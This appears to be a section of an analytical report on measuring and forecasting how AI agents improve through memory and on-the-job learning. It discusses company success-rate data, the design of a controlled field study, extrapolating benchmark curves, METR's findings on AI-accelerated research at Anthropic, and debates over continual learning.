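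Cognizant ran these episodes with its own software, Neuro San, and the result advertises that software. The scores come from the game's simulator, so the company didn't have to judge its own work. But the figure of 40 compares the system with its first attempt. A better baseline would be the average of many episodes by the same agents with their original playbooks. Repeating the series of seven episodes several times would show whether the improvement is reliable.

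### Success rates at OpenAI

OpenAI has measured agents on real work over a longer period. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the second of two reports on how its researchers use coding agents, the company estimates how often agents complete tasks on their own:

| Human time the task would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

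The rates at least doubled in seven months, but these figures describe a whole company's use of agents, and many other things also changed. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April and GPT-6 Astra in September. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la…* (2026), researchers also used agents eleven times as much in October as in May. By October, each researcher's agents did the equivalent of 5.7 working days per calendar day. With that much practice, people probably learned which tasks to hand over and how to describe them.

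OpenAI warns that part of the rise may come from changes in the tasks that researchers delegate. This effect could be large, because agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring the training of a model, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. If researchers had at first delegated only this kind of coding, and later delegated 39% monitoring and 61% coding, the overall success rate would have risen from 25% to 46% ($0.39 \times 79 + 0.61 \times 25 \approx 46$) without any improvement in the agents.

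This example is deliberately extreme. The rates by type aren't specific to tasks of two to four hours, and the real change in the mix was probably smaller. The mix could also have shifted toward harder tasks, since researchers may trust agents with harder work as the agents improve. The success rate would then understate the progress.

The measurement adds further uncertainty. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an outside analysis of these figures, notes that OpenAI updated its method between its September and November reports. He also points out that an agent can fail because a researcher gave it an ambiguous or impossible task, or because one of its tools broke. Clearer requests and more reliable tools would raise the success rate without any change in the agent. The reported rate could also be too high, since TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half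 of two-to-four-hour research tasks* describes work that looked finished but needed substantial correction.

Memory may also have contributed, since long projects accumulate notes and instructions that agents can read. But the figures don't distinguish its effect from the effects of new models, better tools, more experienced users and a different mix of tasks. Any company that compares its agent's results in spring and autumn has the same problem.

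### A field study that would separate the causes

A company could measure the effect of memory by running two copies of an agent for several months, with the same model version, harness and tools throughout. One copy keeps its memory, and the other starts every job with an empty one. The company assigns each incoming job to one of the copies at random, so that harder jobs or better instructions from staff affect both equally.

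None of the company reports above describes such a test. Cognizant and OpenAI compare later results with earlier ones, and Anthropic's customers may have run a controlled comparison but don't describe one. Laboratory studies already have better controls. For example, *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) compares every method with the same average of five runs without memory, on the same model and series of tasks, whereas *Continual Learning Bench* uses a single run as its baseline.

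Random assignment also works for jobs that an agent can do only once, such as sending a customer a refund. A company can't have two agents send the same refund, though it could have both answer the same database question.

The copies have to stay separate, or the wiped one will benefit from the other's experience. If two agents work on the same program, they see each other's code and comments, so the company should assign whole projects at random instead of single jobs. The wiped copy should still receive the handbooks and instructions that any new agent would get. A third copy could use a handbook that staff update by hand, since many companies would do that if they didn't buy a memory system.

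The study needs many jobs. Suppose the wiped copy makes an error in 20% of jobs and the copy with memory in 15%. With an even split, the company needs about 1,800 jobs for an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. If it gives the wiped copy only a tenth of the jobs, it needs about 5,500. But an even split gives the copy with memory only half of the experience it would have in normal use.

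Thousands of jobs done by one agent would still test only one memory. A false note from the first week could spoil hundreds of later jobs, and another company's agent might never write that note. Running several copies of the agent with separate memories, perhaps one for each department, would show how much the results vary.

For each job, the company should record errors, the time staff spend helping the agent, and total cost, including the cost of storing and consolidating memories. The people who check the work shouldn't know which copy did it, and they should also look for errors that nobody noticed at the time. Staff who have corrected the wiped copy ten times for the same mistake may stop correcting it, and a count of interventions alone would then make it seem to need less help.

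The company should report results for each month separately, to reveal any late decline. Each monthly estimate needs about as many jobs as the calculation above gives for the whole study. The company could also give some jobs to a copy of the agent whose memory it froze after the first month. If this copy did as well in the sixth month as the one that kept learning, the later notes would not have helped, and if it did better, they would have made the agent worse.

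Providers regularly retire old models, so the company may have to upgrade before the study ends. It should then upgrade both copies on the same day and report the months before and after the upgrade separately.

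## Using the measured rates in forecasts

A company that has run such a study knows how much memory helped its agent over the past six months. To plan for the next six, it has to extrapolate the measured rate, as people who forecast general AI progress do over longer periods. Some forecasts extrapolate the hours an agent spends on a task, others extrapolate the release dates of new models, and the two kinds can go wrong for different reasons.

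### Extending the curve of a single task

In *EdgeBench*, ByteDance Seed accurately forecast results for hours 6.5 to 12, which is less than twice as far as its data reached. A forecast for a month of continuous work, or 720 hours, would reach 60 times as far as the 12-hour runs.

The table extends Claude Opus 4.8's average score using two curves. The first is the log-sigmoid calculated earlier from its published scores. The second is a straight line in the logarithm of time through its scores at 2 and 12 hours, $S(t) = 39.0 + 6.86\,\ln(t/2)$. All values after hour 12 are calculated from these curves rather than measured.

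| Hours | Log-sigmoid | Straight line in log time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 51.3 | 51.3 |
| 24 | 52.8 | 56.1 |
| 72 | 53.8 | 63.6 |
| 720 | 54.3 | 79.4 |

The two agree at hour 12 but are 25 points apart after a month. The straight line fits the data worse. It is 1.9 points too low at hour 4, and it rises by 1.3 points between hours 10 and 12, when the real score rose by 0.4. Its forecast also depends heavily on the fast early hours. A line through the scores at hours 6 and 12 gives about 70 points after a month, while one through hours 10 and 12 gives about 60.

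The forecast of 54 is still uncertain, because the curve's ceiling comes from the same twelve hours of data and doesn't account for any new approach an agent might find in its second week. ByteDance Seed's longest runs lasted 72 hours and covered only 18 tasks and two models. They support a curve that levels off, since the two projections are already ten points apart by 72 hours. A result in the fifties looks more likely than one in the seventies, but there are no data between 72 and 720 hours to test this.

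Both numbers assume that the agent spends all 720 hours on the same task, with a judge always ready to score it, so neither describes a month of varied work. A company would more likely give the agent about sixty different 12-hour jobs. If nothing carries over between them, the agent starts at the bottom of the curve each time and averages 51.3 on every job. Later jobs will go better than that if the agent's notes help, and worse if the notes have degraded. *EdgeBench* can't show which will happen, but tests on sequences of tasks can.

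A month also leaves more time for failures. ByteDance Seed deliberately counts service interruptions in what its benchmark measures, because deployed agents face them too. An agent that loses its connection for an afternoon every week would fall behind either projection.

### What a three-month doubling needs in order to continue

#### A measure without a maximum

*EdgeBench*'s learning speed can't keep doubling, because the scores stop at 100. A forecaster can partly avoid this problem by using the odds, meaning the points gained divided by the points still missing. Suppose again that the best model starts at 7 points and gains 12, leaving 81 missing. The table compares doubling the points gained every three months with doubling the odds at the same rate.

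| Months ahead | Gain if the points double | Gain if the odds double |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 24 | 21 |
| 6 | 48 | 35 |
| 9 | Impossible | 50 |
| 12 | Impossible | 65 |

Past growth looks almost the same in points and in odds. A rise in the gain from 1.5 to 12 points is eightfold in points and about ninefold in odds. We therefore can't tell from past data which forecast is right, although the two differ by 13 points after six months. Forecasting in odds at least has the advantage that it never predicts an impossible score.

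#### Stable causes

A trend also continues only as long as whatever drives it does, and the pace of improvement recently changed at Anthropic, a leading developer. METR's researchers examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026 and published a report on 5 November, which thezvi quotes at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

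CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's research. METR calls that figure uncertain but is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

The estimate uses scores from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that this index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the removal, saying the details could help other developers go faster. He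 agrees that AI is speeding up the research but says "it's hard to say exactly how much".

The result also depends on which models the index includes. The estimate was about 1.7 before METR added newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. thezvi concedes that one could argue the public models alone show a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. Outside forecasters see only the public models, so they may notice a change of pace months late.

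All but one month of the period behind ByteDance Seed's doubling time falls after October 2025, so the three-month figure may describe an unusually fast period. If learning speed responded to these changes in the same proportion as Anthropic's index, then at the earlier pace it would double every 173 days ($91 \times 1.9$) instead of every 91, and grow about 4-fold in a year instead of 16-fold. If the recent pace doubled, the growth would be about 260-fold. Learning speed may not follow the index this closely, but these figures show how much a forecast depends on assuming a constant pace.

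Progress could slow down or speed up. METR found no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, although its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. Progress could accelerate further if AI does more of the research.

By contrast, *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January update of METR's benchmark, predicts that growth in the time horizon will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It puts growth at about tenfold per year, up from about threefold before 2024. The prediction is based on the compute needed for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward its successes. A developer that uses 1% of its compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold and raise its total compute by only 9%. Once the share is 50%, another tenfold increase would multiply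 the total by 5.5. METR's findings show no sign of a slowdown at Anthropic up to October 2026, but the prediction could still prove right in 2027.

Forecasts from a sudden jump need even more care, because one release isn't enough to distinguish a new trend from a good model. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos, estimates that the time horizon at an 80% success rate had been doubling every three to four months. It calculates that the doubling time would fall to one to two months if growth sped up in proportion to the jump in Mythos's capability score. Over a year, doubling every two months means 64-fold growth, and doubling every month means 4,096-fold. The analysis cautions that the real pace might be slower.

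#### Representative tasks

The tasks used to measure a trend have to resemble the work being forecast. This is difficult even for the most established measure, METR's time horizon. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 tasks and estimated the rest. It also found that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks are in the set. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper bound on the time horizon fell from 4.4 times the central estimate with the old set to 2.3 times with the new one.

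*EdgeBench*'s doubling time comes from 18 tasks in which a judge gives the model quick feedback on its work. A model that learns twice as fast on such tasks may not learn any faster in legal work, where a lawyer may wait a year to find out whether an argument worked and then can't try the same case again with a different one.

### Counting the same progress twice

Multiplying the growth in METR's time horizon by the growth in *EdgeBench*'s learning speed counts learning within a task twice, because the time horizon already includes it. The time horizon doubled every 89 days and the learning speed about every 91 days, so multiplying them would wrongly give growth of about 280-fold in a year.

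A review of METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes a task in which a specialist needs about eight hours to speed up a particular Python program by moving its calculations to a graphics processor. An agent can run the program, read the error messages, find out which changes help and try again. If it learns well from those results, it is more likely to succeed, and success on such tasks lengthens its time horizon.

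Suppose the horizon grows 16-fold in a year. If better learning within tasks accounts for a factor of 4, then better prior knowledge and everything else account for the remaining factor of 4. Multiplying the 16 by another 4 for learning would count the learning improvement twice and give 64.

METR gives agents separate tasks, so the time horizon doesn't measure what an agent remembers from earlier jobs, such as what it learned about a company's database last month. A forecaster may add the effect of memory, but only as a one-time increase. Suppose an agent completes half of all 12-hour jobs without memory and 60% with it. Its odds of success rise from 1 to 1.5. If doubling the length of a job halves those odds, the agent's time horizon on this company's work rises from 12 to 18 hours. At a doubling time of 89 days, newer models would bring the same increase in about 52 days. The company gets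 the increase from memory in addition to the one from newer models, but it has no reason to expect memory to add another 50% every few months. It would also lose some of the gain if a newer model needed the memory less.

Forecasters make the same mistake if they multiply the pace of ByteDance Seed's trend by 1.9 to account for acceleration. This counts the speed-up twice, because nearly all the models in that trend came out after the speed-up began.

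The widely discussed *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) predicts when AI will reach certain levels of ability, such as the full automation of coding and then superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at nearly all mental work. None of its milestones is a rate of learning after deployment. Its forecast for coding starts from the growth of time horizons, which already includes learning within a task, so adding *EdgeBench*'s doubling time would count that learning twice. A separate allowance for memory across jobs might be justified if none of the model's other settings already covers it.

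METR's findings matter more directly to that forecast. The December 2025 version put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the previous version did, largely because it assumed AI would speed up AI research less before then. A doubling of the pace at Anthropic, mostly due to AI, is evidence against that change, though it comes from one company and outsiders can't check most of the data.

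Even a correctly measured speed-up for individual workers wouldn't apply to the company as a whole. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff who used the best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered this very weak evidence, and the company's measured progress had only about doubled.

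### Learning on the job and AI timelines

The measured rates matter more because people disagree about what kind of learning AI needs to do most human work. The survey *Perspectives on continual learning* defined a good continual learner as an agent that updates itself persistently during use, gains new abilities efficiently and doesn't forget old ones. According to two critical comments on the survey, this wording seemed to require changes to the weights, which would exclude a model that writes skills for itself. One respondent gave a scenario a 40% chance but would have given it 65% if it had required working prototypes instead of widespread use. Forecasts of "continual learning" can therefore differ a lot even when forecasters agree about the technology.

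#### Weak learning as a reason for delay

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that AI's poor ability to learn on the job will delay broad automation. One of his examples is a biologist who examines slides to decide whether a dot is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only resembles one. An AI researcher told her it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel replies that every laboratory prepares its slides differently and every job contains many such small tasks, so training a model for each one is impractical, whereas a person can learn them from a few comments by a colleague.

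Patel also sees evidence in developers' spending on training environments that teach models to use Excel or a web browser. This spending would be largely pointless if the models could soon learn such skills on the job. He accepts that, for common tools, teaching a skill once costs less than having every copy learn it separately, but he thinks most jobs depend on knowledge specific to a company. By 2030, he expects significant progress on continual learning and hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue, but not the automation of all knowledge work.

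In June 2026, he returned to the subject in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, which begins with the case against his own view. New employees often need six months before they are worth their cost. If models could fit six months of experience into the context window and learn from it well enough, nobody would need to change the weights.

Epoch AI estimates that a day of reading and thinking takes about 100,000 tokens. At that rate, six months, or about 125 working days, would take 12.5 million tokens, roughly twelve times the largest context windows in common use. Reaching that size would take fewer than four doublings, but windows have hardly grown in 2026. They would also have to remain useful when full. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* warns that a model can become incoherent on inputs much shorter than its stated limit.

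Patel's main objections don't depend on size. Developers improve models by having them attempt the same task thousands of times, which works for programs but not for elections or court cases. He says it is an open question whether practice on repeatable tasks will also teach a model to learn quickly on tasks that can't be repeated. He also objects that what a model learns in context stays there. He estimates that developers use 30% to 50% of their compute to run models for users, and the models learn nothing lasting from it. The context can't keep growing to hold the experience of millions of users, so he concludes that models have to store what they learn in their weights, where compressing it may also help them generalize.

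*Continual-ARC* gives this last point some support. In its tests, only further training of the weights helped with unfamiliar rules, but the model learned from a stronger model rather than from its own experience.

#### Better notes may be enough

*Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that ordinary improvements will be enough for most practical purposes. After each task, the agent writes a few short memories that always stay in its context, and detailed documentation that it can look up. In the essay's example, the context window holds a million tokens and the current task needs 500,000, which leaves 500,000 for memories. An agent that does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens after each fills this space in 50 days. If it adds only 1,000 tokens a day, the space lasts 500 days. By then a new model will have come out, which takes over the notes, compresses them and continues.

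The example's budget looks large enough, since Claude Fable 5's Pokémon notes took up perhaps 11,000 tokens. The handover to a new model is the weaker step, because changing the model badly damaged some of the memories in AgingBench. The essay also assumes that a model can work well with half a million tokens of memories in its context, but Epoch AI's board-game results make that doubtful.

The essay proposes training models to write better notes. Fresh copies of the model would attempt the same task, similar tasks and unrelated tasks with the notes in their context, and the model would earn a reward for their combined performance, minus a penalty for length. The unrelated tasks are meant to teach the model when to ignore a note. The proposal was an untested sketch, but it addresses a problem Zhang and colleagues observed, in which lessons lose the conditions under which they apply.

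On this view, the agent gains information between releases but becomes more capable only when a new model arrives. A forecaster who accepts this view can use the trend across models to estimate ability, and the gain over a stateless run to estimate the effect of knowing a particular job, as long as the forecast counts each only once.

#### A possible jump from changing weights

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* considers a faster route. It argues that models have vast knowledge in their weights and an excellent short-term memory in their context, but no connection between the two. In-context learning probably recombines ideas the model already has, while changes to the weights could form new ones. If a method for changing the weights this way worked at full scale, progress could jump.

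The essay discusses two designs from Google researchers, Titans and Hope. Titans adds a small memory network to the model. This network adjusts its own weights to store surprising input and gradually forgets older material. Hope extends the idea to most of the model, with some parts changing faster than others. In one experiment, a model learned to translate two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. With ordinary in-context learning, it lost the first language when it learned the second, but with three levels of memory that updated at different speeds, it translated almost as well as when it had learned only one.

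These experiments were small. The largest Titans model had 760 million parameters and the largest Hope model trained from scratch had 1.3 billion, although the researchers also adapted an existing 8-billion-parameter model. Running such systems would be expensive. Providers now save money by processing many users' requests together with the same weights, which is much harder if each customer has different weights. The essay therefore predicts that the first uses will be ones where many people can share the same update, or where a large company pays for its own version.

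The measured rates can't be used to predict when such a jump would come or how large it would be, because they all come from agents with fixed weights. A forecast can include the jump only as a separate scenario with its own probability.

#### Forecasting what experience does to one agent

In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues want evaluators to predict how a particular system's behaviour, including its safety, will change with experience. An agent that gets better at its job might also become less careful with private data, and an average learning curve wouldn't show that.

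Researchers have proposed running many copies of a system through long simulated histories, pausing the learning at regular intervals to test each copy. A second program would learn from these records to predict how a deployed system will change. They also warn that this might fail because small differences could grow, as they do in weather forecasting. If the difference between two agents' notes starts at 1% of the size needed to make them behave differently and doubles every five sessions, their behaviour would diverge after about 33 sessions. Measuring the starting state ten times as precisely would extend a useful forecast by only about 17 sessions.

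Another obstacle is that agents can settle into different stable habits. A database agent that wrongly notes on its first day that prices are in dollars may retrieve the note whenever prices come up, and each use makes the note look more reliable. Testing a hundred copies that happened to start with the correct note wouldn't reveal the problem. Pacchiardi and colleagues present both obstacles as plausible but unproven, and recommend testing current systems for them. Until someone does, a rate averaged over many agents is a poor forecast for a single agent.

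### Rules for use

The table gives a range for each kind of forecast. The limits of each range are judgements based on the cases above, not results from any single study.

| Forecast | Rate to use | How far ahead | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on many long tasks | Log-sigmoid fitted to the same agent and tasks | Up to twice the observed time | About one point, as in *EdgeBench*'s test up to hour 12 |
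| Result of one long job | Final scores of repeated runs | The length of those runs | The full spread of the scores |
| Later jobs by the same agent | Gain over a stateless run, from the latest part of the sequence | As many jobs as the test covered | An interval that includes chance in both runs and allows for a loss |
| Learning speed of the next leading models | Three-month doubling, applied to the odds | About six months | Doubling times from two to six months |
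| Length of task that later models can do | Trend in time horizons, with no added term for learning speed | While the tasks still cover the forecast lengths | The interval for the latest model as well as for the trend |

The range of two to six months is wide because there is little evidence. Its lower end is close to the lower end of *TasteVal*'s interval for the compute multiplier, and using the pace before October 2025 would lengthen three months to nearly six. In the example with a gain of 12 points, the six-month forecast would be 35 points, with a range from 21 to 50. A two-year forecast would have to assume eight doublings, but the trend has so far covered fewer than three.

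Forecasters should apply METR's acceleration figure only to trends that end before October 2025, and should use the range from 1.3 to 3 rather than 1.9 alone. The figure describes Anthropic, so a forecast for the whole industry also needs evidence from other developers.

A forecast of time horizons can include the gain from memory once, as measured on the same kind of work. When a company changes its model, it has to measure that gain again by testing the new model with and without the old notes.
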